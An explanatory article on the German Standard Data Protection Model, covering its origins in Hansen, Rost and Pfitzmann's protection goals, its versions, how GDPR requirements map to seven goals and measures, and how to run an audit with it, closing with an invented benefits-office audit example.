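# Marit Hansen and the Standard Data Protection Model as a supervisory method

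## Where the model came from and what Marit Hansen contributed

The Standard Data Protection Model (SDM, German Standard-Datenschutzmodell) is a method for advising on and auditing the processing of personal data. Germany's data protection authorities developed it to turn the requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into safeguards that an auditor can check. Companies and public bodies can also use it when they plan a system or need to show that it complies with the law. The model groups the legal requirements under a short list of protection goals, which are properties such as confidentiality and transparency. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist who by 2015 headed the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, contributed to the early work on those goals and later wrote about them for engineers.

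### What the authorities needed

The GDPR came into force in May 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It puts most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it protects the data subject, the person the data are about. Article 5 sets out the principles, including that processing must be lawful, fair, transparent and limited to its purpose, and must use no more data than necessary. To put these principles into practice, controllers must take technical and organisational measures, such as encryption or staff rules, in proportion to the risk to people's rights and freedoms. They must also regularly review whether the measures work.

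A controller still has to decide which measures are enough. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), version 3.1 of the model, says this is difficult because the relevant requirements are scattered across the whole regulation and some are more concrete than others. Data minimisation can be applied almost as written, but other requirements must first be derived from the data subjects' rights and the controllers' duties.

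Lawyers read the regulation and engineers build the system, but a legal norm does not translate directly into a technical function. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2015), version 0.9, therefore presents the goals as a common language for the two professions. In AK Technik's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2015), the proceedings of a workshop in Hanover, Meike Kamp of the Berlin authority asked how a lawyer can be sure that the technology does what the law requires. Kamp proposed asking what the norm is meant to achieve, assigning it to a goal, and then looking for the technical function that achieves that goal.

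The authorities also risked judging the same processing differently. Germany has a federal commissioner, sixteen state commissioners and a separate Bavarian office for the private sector, which coordinate through the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK). Schleswig-Holstein's authority is the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD) in Kiel. Hansen (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, a talk she gave in Stockholm as the state's Privacy and Information Commissioner, described ULD as responsible for both public bodies and private companies. Two authorities can easily end up judging the same processing, because a tax or civil registration system may run in several states at once and an online shop usually operates across borders. The GDPR makes agreement more important because its consistency mechanism draws the national authorities into joint consultations.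 One stated hope for the SDM was that the German authorities would take a common position in Europe, and for that they first had to reach the same judgement at home.

### From three goals to six

Information security already had a common vocabulary based on three classic goals. These are confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot get at the data), integrity (nobody alters the data improperly) and availability (the data are there when needed). In *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012) noted that this triad was in use in the early 1980s and remained in use despite decades of proposals to change or extend it. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) built its widely used method, IT-Grundschutz, around the same three goals, with concrete safeguards that an auditor can check one by one.

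However, the three goals mainly protect the organisation. A company may guard its customer database perfectly against intruders and still combine the data in ways its customers never agreed to. In data protection terms, the company itself is then the source of the risk.

Martin Rost of ULD, who told the history of the SDM at the Hanover workshop, said the success of IT-Grundschutz made this worse. In 2007 the BSI's catalogue gained a data protection module with 13 threats and 16 measures, on the initiative of the authorities' own technical working group. In Rost's view, this made data protection a subset of IT security. Around 2010, auditors who asked for data protection documents were given security documentation and told that it covered data protection as well.

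By then, work on the alternative had already begun. In November 2008 Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Dresden, sent Hansen an internal working paper on protection goals. It criticised earlier work for not structuring the set of goals, and for not examining whether the set was complete or how the goals strengthen, weaken or exclude one another. According to Rost, ULD saw the paper's potential at once, but Pfitzmann's own assistants did not.

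A draft of April 2009 arranged the goals along a single line. After discussion, three axes replaced the line, and Rost and Pfitzmann published an article on the goals, "Datenschutz-Schutzziele revisited", in the June 2009 issue of the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. Three goals had now been added to the classic ones. Unlinkability keeps data collected for different purposes apart, transparency lets the people involved understand the processing, and intervenability lets data subjects exercise their rights and lets the controller step in. Intervenability was for a while called "contingency", but participants at a meeting in Magdeburg dropped that name because it was hard to explain.

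The participants at the Magdeburg meeting also made two decisions with longer-term consequences. They derived the goals from legal requirements instead of tying them to information security rulebooks, and they widened the focus from personal data to the whole procedure in which an organisation uses that data. The first decision later allowed the DSK to maintain that the SDM adds no requirements to existing law.

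Rost was describing his own project, and his account is the only source for the detail about November 2008. The general dating is better supported. A slide by ULD (2010) dates the start of work on the privacy-specific goals to summer 2009, and Zwingelberg and Hansen also wrote that a few researchers and the German commissioners began discussing the extended triad in 2009.

In March 2010 the commissioners' conference published a reform paper, "Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert" (a modern data protection law for the 21st century). In it, the conference asked lawmakers to replace the list of security measures annexed to the old Federal Data Protection Act, popularly called the "ten commandments", with the six goals. Schleswig-Holstein wrote all six into its state law in 2012, in the Magdeburg wording. An attempt to get them into the international privacy standard ISO 29100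 failed. Rost reported that the negotiators could agree on no more than a collection of eleven privacy principles.

The Datenschutzkonferenz holds that the European legislator took up the concept of the goals in Article 5 of the GDPR. This is a generous reading, because only some of the goals appear there by name. "Unlinkability" and "intervenability" do not, and connecting them with purpose limitation and the rights of data subjects depends on the SDM's own mapping.

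### Hansen's part

Hansen was an obvious person for Pfitzmann to write to. They had already written a well-known paper together on the terminology of anonymity, which is the subject of Bialski's interview in *The terms of anonymity*. The European Commission had also appointed Hansen as an expert in its working group on privacy and technology in 2007.

In their paper, Hansen and Harald Zwingelberg, also of ULD, applied the new goals to electronic identity cards. The Swedish and Estonian cards carried a national personal number that public bodies and companies both used, which makes it easy to merge records from different parts of someone's life. The German card contained only its own serial number. Judging the cards on unlinkability brings out this difference, whereas judging them only on confidentiality, integrity and availability would not, because all of them might be equally secure.

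Zwingelberg and Hansen also expected the common language to work because security specialists are used to goals and lawyers are used to weighing conflicting aims. The six goals do conflict. For example, an archive that nobody can alter has complete integrity, but nobody can erase a person's data from it. Zwingelberg and Hansen also warned that the goals do not determine whether the processing is lawful in the first place, and the SDM has kept to that warning ever since.

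The best-known text came three years later. Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, presented the six goals at a workshop in May 2015 as a common scheme for the legal, technical, economic and societal sides of privacy. For each goal they surveyed existing techniques and open research questions. Hansen and colleagues arranged the goals as a six-pointed star, in which each goal faces its opposite:

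| Goal | Taken to the extreme | Opposing goal | Taken to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No access to data or services | Availability | Full access for everybody |
| Integrity | No changes to data or process | Intervenability | All types of changes |
| Unlinkability | No linkable data | Transparency | Full linkability and disclosure |

No real system can be at both ends of an axis, so a designer has to choose a point on each axis and justify the choice.

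The goals were already six years old when the 2015 paper appeared, though it is easily mistaken for their origin because it is in English and easier to find than the German work. The DSK had approved version 0.8 of the SDM handbook in October 2014. Rost and Bock, in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, had also set out the goals for readers interested in privacy by design, the idea of building privacy into systems from the start. In the 2015 paper, Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Rost added a survey for engineers, with techniques attached to each goal.

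In her Stockholm talk that October, Hansen applied the goals to auditing and explained the procedure in the SDM handbook. She also said that engineers had written so little about intervenability because it is hard to formalise and measure, and because the IT system alone often cannot provide it. Intervenability needs a running system with people responsible for it, and a laboratory prototype has no help desk or operator who can overrule an automated decision. This may be why it has been more popular with supervisors than with researchers.

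Hansen is not a named author of the SDM. *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell*, version 1.0 (Bock, Ernestus and colleagues, 2016), lists eleven authors from eight authorities. Two of them, Kirsten Bock and Rost, worked at ULD. Hansen received the paper that started the work, co-wrote two of the texts that explained the goals to an international audience, and promoted the use of the goals in audits. Rost and Pfitzmann wrote the 2009 article, and the working group wrote the handbook.

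### Six goals or seven

Hansen's papers set out six goals, while the current SDM has seven because it lists data minimisation separately. Hansen and colleagues treated data minimisation as an aspect of unlinkability (and of confidentiality), reasoning that data nobody holds cannot be linked to anything.

When Rost presented the SDM to the DSK's technical working group, the AK Technik, in February 2013, its members objected to ranking data thrift (the term German law then used for the principle) below unlinkability. The drafting group conceded and placed it ahead of the other six goals, so version 0.9 has one "fundamental" goal and six "elementary" ones. By version 3.1, the main list had dropped that distinction and presented all seven side by side.

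The drafters changed the German word for "goal" at the same time, from *Schutzziel* (protection goal) to *Gewährleistungsziel* (roughly, a goal whose fulfilment one must guarantee). The Datenschutzkonferenz gave three reasons in version 0.9. The old word's meaning had become too narrow through its use in IT security. The new word referred back to a 2008 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the guaranteed confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. Some state laws also already listed *Schutzziele*, and the authorities did not want to appear to be adding to that list without a legislature's approval.

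English readers see little of this, because the Datenschutzkonferenz's *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016), the translation of version 1.0, kept the term "protection goals". In its summary, *The standard data protection model*, the federal commissioner (BfDI) calls the same seven goals "guarantees to be achieved" and uses "no concatenation" for unlinkability.

### Who owns the model, and how it has changed

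The DSK commissions and owns the SDM. The AK Technik manages the project and appears in the imprint as publisher, and a subgroup edits the model. Rost led that subgroup for version 3.1. Authorities, controllers and data protection officers can propose changes, and the DSK decides on them.

The DSK's support grew in steps. It allowed version 0.8 only as an internal working paper, though it soon let outside experts comment. The later versions are these:

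| Version | Date | What the DSK did | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 September–1 October 2015 | Recommended it | Still rests on German law and the 1995 EU directive |
| 1.0 | 9–10 November 2016 | Noted it with approval, as a trial version | Brings in the GDPR alongside the old German law |
| 1.1 | 25–26 April 2018 | Adopted it, still as a trial version | Refers to the GDPR alone |
| 2.0 | November 2019 | Adopted it | New five-part structure, with a fuller list of GDPR requirements and a chapter on data protection management |
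| 2.0b | 2020 | Issued it as an interim revision | No separate entry in the later change log |
| 3.0 | 24 November 2022 | Adopted it | Rewritten risk chapter with four risk types, and the "SDM cube" for modelling a processing activity |
| 3.1 | 14 May 2024 | Adopted it | New chapter on the means of processing, with structure and logic unchanged |

The November 2016 vote was unanimous except that Bavaria abstained. The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) recorded the abstention on the title page of version 1.0 without giving a reason, and Bavaria's motives remain unclear. The title page of the DSK's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2018), version 1.1, records a unanimous decision with no abstention.

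The change log dates version 2.0 to 5 November 2019, but DataGuidance's *Germany* reports that ULD released the text and the DSK adopted it on 6 November.

Version 3.0 of the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2022) rewrote the risk chapter, a more important change than the table indicates. In 2015 Rost had described the SDM as a competitor to the "risk-based approach" then gaining ground in Brussels. He feared that data protection would stop addressing the unequal power between organisations and people, and would be reduced to individuals privately managing their own risks. Hansen had similar doubts. After listing the four textbook ways to treat a risk (avoid it, reduce it, share it or accept it), she asked how they could apply to the violation of a basic right. A company can accept a risk to its own money, but it is much less clear that it can accept a risk to somebody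 else's rights.

The early SDM worked mainly with "protection need", a term from IT-Grundschutz. The GDPR then made risk central, and version 3.0 of the SDM was revised to emphasise it. The model still took the data subject's point of view, so the risks that count are those to people's rights and freedoms.

There may be a newer version than 3.1. 2B Advice's *What is the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM)?* (June 2025) gives 3.1a as the latest revision. Because that page comes from a vendor and not the DSK, version 3.1 is safer to cite.

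## Turning GDPR requirements into protection goals and measures

The SDM turns GDPR requirements into measures in three steps, set out in Parts B, C and D of the handbook. The authorities identify what the regulation requires a controller to achieve by technical or organisational means, sort these requirements under the seven protection goals, and list measures for each goal. The controller must settle the purpose and legal basis of the processing before applying the model.

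### From the articles to a list of requirements

Part B of version 3.1 contains 23 core requirements, which in principle apply to all processing of personal data. The Datenschutzkonferenz took them from these parts of the GDPR:

| Source | Number | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | 7 | Transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limitation, integrity, confidentiality |
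| Article 5(2) | 1 | Accountability (being able to prove compliance) |
| Data subjects' rights, from Article 12 | 8 | Help with exercising rights, identifying the person who asks, rectification, erasure, restriction of processing, data portability, intervention in automated decisions, profiling free of errors and discrimination |
| Articles 25 and 32 | 5 | Data protection by default, availability, resilience, recoverability, regular evaluation |
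| Articles 32 to 34 | 2 | Remedying data breaches, adequate monitoring |

Two more requirements apply only in certain cases. A controller must manage consent when the processing is based on it, and must be able to carry out an authority's orders.

The authorities had to infer some of these requirements. For example, Article 58 allows an authority to suspend data transfers to recipients outside the EU. The article does not mention software, but a controller can only obey such an order if it can locate the recipients and control transfers by country. Similarly, under the right to restriction, a controller has to mark the data concerned, and the Datenschutzkonferenz infers that the mark must limit what the system can do with them.

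The handbook's text bases availability on Article 5(1)(e), which is doubtful because that provision deals with how long a controller may keep data. Article 5(1)(f), which protects data against accidental loss, would fit better. The requirement still has a firm legal basis, because Article 32 names availability.

### From requirements to goals

Part C defines the seven goals, and Part D gives typical measures for each:

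| Goal | Definition | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The controller processes only the personal data that the purpose needs, and also limits the extent of processing, the storage period and access | Collecting fewer details about each person; hiding fields that a clerk does not need |
| Availability | Authorised people can reach the data without delay and use them properly in the intended process | Backups under a tested plan; stand-ins for absent staff |
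| Integrity | Systems keep to their specification, and data stay intact, complete, correct and up to date | Limits on who can change data; checksums |
| Confidentiality | No unauthorised person can see or use the data | Encryption; access rights based on roles |
| Unlinkability | Nobody combines personal data, especially data collected for different purposes | A different pseudonym for each purpose; closed interfaces between systems |
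| Transparency | Data subjects, operators and supervisors can each see, to the degree they need, what happens to which data, why, and who is responsible | An inventory of processing activities; logs of access and changes |
| Intervenability | Data subjects can exercise their rights promptly and effectively, and the controller can step into the processing at any time | A single contact point; a way to switch off one function without affecting the rest |

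The three goals from information security have a wider meaning here than a security specialist might expect. "Unauthorised" people include the controller's own staff in uninvolved departments, and technicians at a service provider who do not need the data for their work. Availability includes being able to find the data and display them in human-readable form.

The Datenschutzkonferenz then assigns the requirements to the goals. Several appear more than once:

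| Goal | Requirements assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Data minimisation, storage limitation, data protection by default |
| Availability | Availability, recoverability, resilience, remedying breaches |
| Integrity | Integrity, accuracy, error-free and non-discriminatory profiling, resilience, remedying breaches, monitoring |
| Confidentiality | Confidentiality, resilience, remedying breaches |
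| Unlinkability | Purpose limitation |
| Transparency | Transparency for data subjects, accountability, monitoring, consent management |
| Intervenability | Identification, help with exercising rights, rectification, erasure, restriction, portability, intervention in automated decisions, data protection by default, remedying breaches, consent management, authorities' orders |
| No goal | Regular evaluation |

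The 25 requirements are divided very unevenly among the protection goals. Intervenability covers eleven of them and unlinkability only one, purpose limitation. The match between unlinkability and purpose limitation is also the least exact, because a company can misuse data for a new purpose without combining them with other data. The measures for unlinkability make up for this by limiting how staff may use data and setting a fixed procedure for any change of purpose, so the goal covers more in practice than its name and definition suggest.

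Accuracy falls under integrity because wrong or outdated data are defective even if nobody has tampered with them. The right to have an error corrected falls under intervenability because somebody has to be able to change the record. Deletion is also divided between two goals, although the technical operation may be identical. Storage limitation, which obliges the controller to delete data no longer needed for their purpose, falls under data minimisation, while erasure at a person's request falls under intervenability.

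Default settings fall under data minimisation, because an app must start with only the processing its purpose needs, and under intervenability, because only the user may switch on anything further. Resilience falls under availability, integrity and confidentiality, because all three must hold up under unexpectedly heavy load. The Datenschutzkonferenz assumes that a controller who has implemented the other goals to a mature standard will also have enough resilience.

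Regular evaluation has no goal of its own, because the Datenschutzkonferenz treats it as a recurring process that covers all the other requirements.

### Generic measures and the reference catalogue

Part D lists generic measures that many authorities have tried out in audits over the years. ULD's *Wie viel ITGS steckt im SDM?* (2025), slides from its summer academy, puts their number at 65 as of 2021, and the lists in version 3.1 still add up to 65. Transparency has the most, with 14, and availability the fewest, with seven. Each measure carries the number of the requirement it serves, so a reader can trace it back to the regulation.

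The specific measures are in the reference catalogue, an annex made up of modules (*Bausteine*). ULD counted about 400 of them in 2021. The IT-Planungsrat (2016), the council in which Germany's federal and state governments coordinate their IT, published an early extract while the catalogue was still under construction. According to the extract, the catalogue uses modules because one measure often serves several requirements, and several modules can refer to it without repeating it. By 2020 the council was recommending the SDM to all of German public administration.

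The state data protection commissioner (LfDI) of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern distributes the modules, which include *Baustein 11 „Aufbewahren“* (2020), *Baustein 42 „Dokumentieren“* (2020), *Baustein 43 „Protokollieren“* (2020), *Baustein 60 „Löschen und Vernichten“* (2020) and *Baustein 62 „Einschränken der Verarbeitung“* (2020).

| Module | Subject | Goals it mainly serves | Valid since |
|---|---|---|---|
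| 11 | Retention | Availability, integrity, confidentiality, data minimisation | 6 October 2020 |
| 42 | Documentation | Transparency | 2 September 2020 |
| 43 | Logging | Transparency | 2 September 2020 |
| 60 | Deletion and destruction | Data minimisation, unlinkability, integrity, confidentiality, intervenability | 2 September 2020 |
| 62 | Restriction of processing | Data minimisation, unlinkability, integrity, confidentiality, intervenability | 6 October 2020 |

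These editions are labelled SDM 2.0 and give no end date. They differ from version 3.1 in places. For example, modules 42 and 43 assign regular evaluation to the protection goal of transparency, while the newer handbook doesn't assign it to any goal.

The modules use the words MUST, SHALL and SHOULD to express how critical the Datenschutzkonferenz considers a measure in a typical case, but a measure is not compulsory just because it is in the catalogue. A controller can leave out a measure that would be pointless or disproportionate in its situation, or replace it with another of similar effect. It must then document how far it departed from the catalogue and why, and make sure people are still adequately protected. A controller may also need more than the catalogue offers.

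### One requirement from article to evidence

Under Article 5(1)(e), for example, a doctor's practice may keep treatment records that identify its patients for no longer than the purpose requires. The SDM assigns this requirement, storage limitation, to data minimisation. Module 60 lists 26 measures for deletion, grouped under data, systems and processes.

The practice first sets a retention period. LfDI Mecklenburg-Vorpommern cites the German rule that doctors must keep such records for ten years after treatment ends, unless another law requires longer. The practice also needs a deletion concept, a document that should state each retention period and the event that starts it, which here is the end of treatment. The practice must decide who checks, orders and carries out deletions.

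The software has to record when each treatment ended so that it can identify records due for deletion. It also has to be able to delete one patient's record without damaging the others. Deletion is complete only when neither the practice nor any company processing data on its behalf still has a copy. It is not enough to quick-format a disk, forbid staff to look at the data or promise not to use them.

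The practice then has several pieces of evidence. The record of processing activities required by Article 30 gives the retention period, the deletion concept sets out the rule, and a deletion log shows whether the system followed it, which a written rule alone cannot prove because it only records what the practice intended.

Beginners can follow a simpler version of this process. *Anleitung für die Arbeitshilfe für das Standard-Datenschutzmodell*, published by Stiftung Datenschutz, a foundation set up by the federal government, explains an Excel tool for small companies and charities. In its example, an employee checking how the company handles job applications selects the processing activity "application", then the goal of data minimisation, then pseudonymisation as a measure. After reading what the measure requires, the employee describes what the company has done and marks the measure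 as fully implemented, partly implemented, not implemented or not relevant. The tool turns the answers into a chart and a PDF report. The report is useful documentation, but it is weaker evidence than a deletion log because it contains only what the employee entered.

### Breaking down a processing activity

The SDM examines a whole processing activity, meaning a business process with a defined purpose, and not only the software an organisation uses for it. The Datenschutzkonferenz divides each activity into three components: the personal data, the technical systems and services, and the processes. The GDPR itself names the first two. The SDM adds processes because data can pass through several systems and it must remain clear who is responsible at each point.

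The activity also has three levels. In the doctor's practice they might look like this:

1. The business process is treating patients and documenting the treatment. This is where the practice defines the purpose, the data it needs and who may do what.
2. The application level consists of the practice software and the staff who work with it.
3. The infrastructure level consists of the database, operating system, network and storage underneath.

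The purpose set at the first level limits what may be done at the two levels below it. The software must not collect extra data merely for convenience. A database administrator who manages access rights normally has no need to read the patients' records, so the practice should prevent the administrator from doing so.

Version 3.1 also separates equipment that supports the activity directly, such as an email system, from equipment that only reduces the activity's risks, such as a backup system. Either kind can create additional personal data. For example, a videoconferencing system holds user accounts and email addresses as well as what people discuss in the meeting.

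Finally, the SDM divides the activity by what happens to the data. Article 4 of the GDPR lists 14 operations, such as collecting, storing and erasing. The Datenschutzkonferenz combines similar ones and adds a few to make nine groups: collecting, preparing, retaining, editing, using, providing, combining, restricting and disposing of data. A simpler version has four life-cycle phases: collection, keeping data ready (preparing and retaining), use (the other five groups) and disposal. Data can move back and forth between the two middle phases many times before disposal.

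### The SDM cube

The "SDM cube" combines these divisions. One axis has the groups of operations, the second has the three levels, and the third has the seven protection goals. The components need no separate axis, because processes belong to the first level, systems and services to the second or third, and data to all three. With all nine groups of operations, the cube has 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 cells, and with the four life-cycle phases instead, it has 4 × 3 × 7 = 84.

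Each cell is a place to look for a requirement or a risk. For the doctor's practice, disposal and data minimisation meet in three cells, one on each level. The practice needs a retention period on the business level, a function that finds expired records on the application level, and a way to handle backups on the infrastructure level. Someone who checked only the practice software could easily miss the backups.

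A full list of 189 questions would be unwieldy, so the Datenschutzkonferenz suggests looking at two axes at a time:

- Operations and goals together bring out the different demands of, say, collecting data and transmitting them.
- Levels and goals together show that one goal takes different forms. For transparency, the person might get a receipt, the application might keep a log of the business transaction, and the database might keep a technical log.
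- Operations and levels together show how a risk can spread, for example from a shared database into every process that uses it.

Not every cell needs its own measure, because many activities do not include all nine groups of operations and one measure can cover several cells. For simpler processing with low or normal risk, the four phases may be enough. The cube helps an auditor notice gaps, but it does not show whether a measure is good enough.

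### When goals conflict

The Datenschutzkonferenz asks controllers to consider how each measure affects protection goals other than those it is meant to serve. For example, a controller needs a record of who did what with the data to provide transparency, and may need to log everything its employees do. But such a log is itself a large collection of personal data, which conflicts with data minimisation, and the employer could use it to unlawfully monitor employees' performance and behaviour.

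Measures such as logging can create risks of their own, so the SDM applies protective measures to them too. The controller can move the logs to a dedicated server that administrators of the production systems cannot reach, and can sign and encrypt them. If the log creates a greater risk than the one it was meant to reduce, the controller has to reconsider the design. Encryption does not reduce the amount of data logged, so the controller still has to ask whether it needs to record everything.

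Deletion causes a similar problem. The practice needs a log to prove that it deleted a patient's data, but a log containing those data would preserve them. LfDI Mecklenburg-Vorpommern therefore requires deletion logs to leave out anything that the controller had to delete.

Availability conflicts with data minimisation in backups, because backups are meant to preserve data, and removing one person's data from them can be slow and may damage the rest. Under Module 60, the controller can wait for the backup to be overwritten on schedule if deleting the data separately would take about as long. After restoring a backup, the controller must immediately delete again any data it had already deleted from the live system. Where people need a high level of protection, it may have to delete data from the backups outside the normal schedule, for example by loading a copy into a separate system, deleting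 the data there and saving the rest again.

These solutions are specific to each case. The SDM makes a conflict between goals visible, as Hansen and her co-authors intended with their opposing pairs, but it has no formula for weighing transparency against data minimisation, so the controller has to decide and be able to justify the decision.

### Do the goals blur binding rules?

The Datenschutzkonferenz writes that the goals can be understood as *Optimierungsgebote*, or requirements to optimise. Legal theorists use this term for norms that people can fulfil to varying degrees, unlike rules, which they either keep or break. Many duties in the GDPR are rules. For example, a controller must tell people within a month what it has done about their request, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If these duties become part of a goal to be optimised, a controller might conclude that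 excellent encryption makes up for answering requests late.

The Datenschutzkonferenz replies that the SDM adds nothing to existing law, and this largely answers the charge that the authorities invent duties. The closest thing to a new duty is the obligation to document departures from the catalogue, but it applies only to users of the SDM, and accountability under the GDPR would require much the same record. The reply does not settle the objection about optimisation, because a model that adds nothing to the law can still make it look less strict than it is.

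According to the handbook's chapter on risk, a controller may not leave a requirement unmet and accept the resulting risk, especially where the principles of Article 5 are concerned. It can only choose how to meet the requirement, since the GDPR asks for "appropriate" measures. On this reading, a controller can decide how strong its encryption should be or how to design its logs, but it must still meet the one-month deadline.

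This protection works only if users check the requirements behind the goals. Even the 23 requirements do not cover all of the law, because the SDM leaves out sector-specific legislation and very detailed provisions. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that users still have to read the rules, including those on technical and organisational measures. For example, the practice would not find the ten-year retention period for medical records in the list of requirements.

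## Carrying out an audit with the model

An auditor using the SDM first examines the facts and the law, then turns to the protection goals. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes the procedure as a cycle of planning, implementing, checking and improving, which it adapted from quality management. Controllers go through the cycle for their own processing, and supervisory authorities usually follow the same order when they audit someone else's.

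### Facts and lawfulness

The auditor first finds out which organisations take part in the processing, who is responsible for each part, which data pass through which systems, and who checks the work. This includes supporting processes such as backups. A few conversations may be enough for a simple activity, while a larger one may require standard questionnaires. Either way, the auditor needs a structured summary for the later steps.

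The next step is the legal review. The processing must have a clear and legitimate purpose and one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the data subject's interests do not outweigh. Processing of health data and other special categories must also meet the conditions of Article 9. The reviewer determines which data the purpose requires, who may receive them, and whether the controller has the necessary agreements with partners and service providers. The reviewer must also decide whether the intrusion into people's rights is proportionate to the purpose.

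A favourable SDM audit does not prove that the processing is lawful. If an employer secretly filmed its staff and stored the recordings with excellent encryption and strict access controls, an auditor who looked only at those measures could give the employer good marks for confidentiality, even though it had no right to film.

The lawyer may need to repeat the legal review. If engineers later find a way to achieve the purpose with less data, the lawyer has to reassess which data are necessary.

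### The threshold analysis

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a documented risk analysis, where processing is likely to be high-risk. To find out whether it is, the controller must run a short "threshold analysis" for every processing activity. It must also keep a record of its reasoning, even if the answer is no. The Datenschutzkonferenz suggests four checks, in any order:

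- Is the activity on the authorities' own list of processing that always needs an impact assessment?
- Is it one of the especially risky cases in Article 35(3), such as extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions about them?
- Does it meet any of nine criteria that the European data protection authorities have agreed on?
- Do its nature, scope, circumstances or purposes raise the risk in some other way, judging by practical experience and court decisions?

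The nine European criteria are:

1. evaluating or scoring people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. processing on a large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people
8. innovative use of technology or new organisational solutions
9. processing that itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

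As a rule of thumb, an activity that meets two of the criteria is likely to be high-risk, though a single criterion can be enough.

### Risk and protection need

The controller then looks for specific risks by asking what harm people could suffer, which events could cause it, and which actions or circumstances could lead to those events. It rates each risk by the severity of the harm and its likelihood, usually with a matrix, and documents the reasons. Besides harm such as financial loss or injury, the DSK treats unlawful processing as harm in itself, even if the person never notices any further consequence.

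Version 3.1 distinguishes four types of risk. The examples here are only illustrations:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The processing intrudes on people's rights more than it should | An insurer collects exact routes when a summary would do |
| B | Measures to reduce the intrusion are missing or ineffective, or nobody checks them often enough | A retention period exists on paper, but nobody deletes anything |
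| C | Information security measures have the same failings | A server runs without security updates |
| D | The security measures themselves violate data protection | A camera guarding a server room also films staff at their desks |

Type A largely falls outside the SDM because it concerns whether the intrusion is proportionate, which is a question for the legal review. Type D is easy to miss because the people who install a camera or a malware scanner think of it as protection.

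The protection need is determined by the initial risk, which is the risk the processing would pose without any safeguards. If that risk is low or normal, people have a normal protection need, and if it is high, they have a high one. Safeguards lower the risk but leave the protection need unchanged. For example, encrypting HIV test results makes it less likely that a stranger will read them, but the patients still need just as much protection. If their protection need fell with the risk, a clinic could encrypt the results, reclassify them as ordinary data and drop its other safeguards.

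For high risks, the Datenschutzkonferenz recommends a strategy in five steps:

1. Implement the reference measures for normal risk.
2. Add further measures from the catalogue.
3. Devise measures for the individual case, such as releasing a sensitive operation only on request and stopping it if something goes wrong.
4. Make existing measures stronger, for example with longer encryption keys.
5. Protect the measures themselves, as with signed and encrypted logs.

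The controller repeats these steps until protection is adequate. It can also remove the source of the risk. For example, if an automated retrieval system cannot block unnecessary queries, the controller can stop using it and send the data case by case. In rare cases, such as danger to life, people may have a very high protection need. The catalogue's measures are not designed for such cases and can serve only as a starting point.

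A controller must reduce these risks, not merely insure itself against them, and it may accept only the risk that remains after it has achieved adequate protection. If it cannot achieve adequate protection, it may not begin the processing. If a high risk remains despite its measures, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority.

### Comparing targets with findings

An auditor cannot test a goal such as availability until someone has defined it for the activity being audited. The controller therefore sets target values: how long the data may be unavailable before people are harmed, how quickly corrections must take effect, who may see which data, and when each record must be deleted. The controller should set these values before deciding what to log, because otherwise the logs may not contain the evidence the auditor needs.

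The target-actual comparison has two stages. In the functional stage, the auditor compares the target values with those found in operation, and the reference measures with the measures actually in place. In the legal stage, the auditor assesses whether the differences endanger the principles of Article 5 of the GDPR or the protection goals. For example, an engineer can establish that a log is missing, but deciding whether this violates the GDPR requires a legal judgement.

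The controller then ranks the defects and decides what to change. A supervisory authority can recommend or demand the changes, or demand that the controller stop the processing if proportionate means cannot make it lawful. After that the cycle starts again. A new system may go through the cycle three times, in testing, in a pilot and in regular operation.

Auditors can often find missing or badly implemented measures easily, but it is harder to judge a controller that has chosen a measure outside the catalogue. The auditor first asks whether the alternative is suitable in principle, and then whether its actual design matches the risk. The controller has to show that the alternative is functionally equivalent, meaning that it has the same effect as the reference measure. This leaves room for new technology and unusual organisations, but the DSK provides no scale for equivalence, so two auditors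 could disagree about the same measure.

### An invented example: the benefits office

Imagine a municipal benefits office with 12,000 files. The legal review has found that the office performs a public task and needs the data it collects. The files contain health and income details about people who depend on the payments, so the activity meets at least two of the nine European criteria (sensitive data and vulnerable people). The office has carried out an impact assessment and found a high protection need. The auditor now compares its target values with what is happening in practice:

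| Target | Finding | Protection goal | GDPR provision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office keeps no file past its deletion date | 1,800 of 12,000 files are overdue (15%) | Data minimisation | Article 5(1)(e) | Delete the overdue files; have the software list expired files every month |
| Only the 25 staff who need the files can open them | 38 staff have access, 13 too many | Confidentiality | Articles 5(1)(f) and 32(1)(b) | Withdraw the 13 access rights; review rights whenever staff change jobs |
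| The office handles every erasure request on time | It handled 46 of 50 on time (92%) | Intervenability | Articles 12(3) and 17(1) | Settle the four late requests; track deadlines and appoint a deputy |

The auditor still has to check why the files were kept and why the replies were late. Some of the 1,800 files may be evidence in a pending court case, which could justify keeping them. The four late replies may not all be violations either, because Article 12(3) allows an extension for complex or numerous requests if the office tells the person within the first month. Without a valid extension, each late reply is a defect, even if the office answered 92% of requests on time.

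The gaps also make one another worse. The 13 extra employees can open files that should no longer exist, so the auditor would check the access logs to see whether any of them did.

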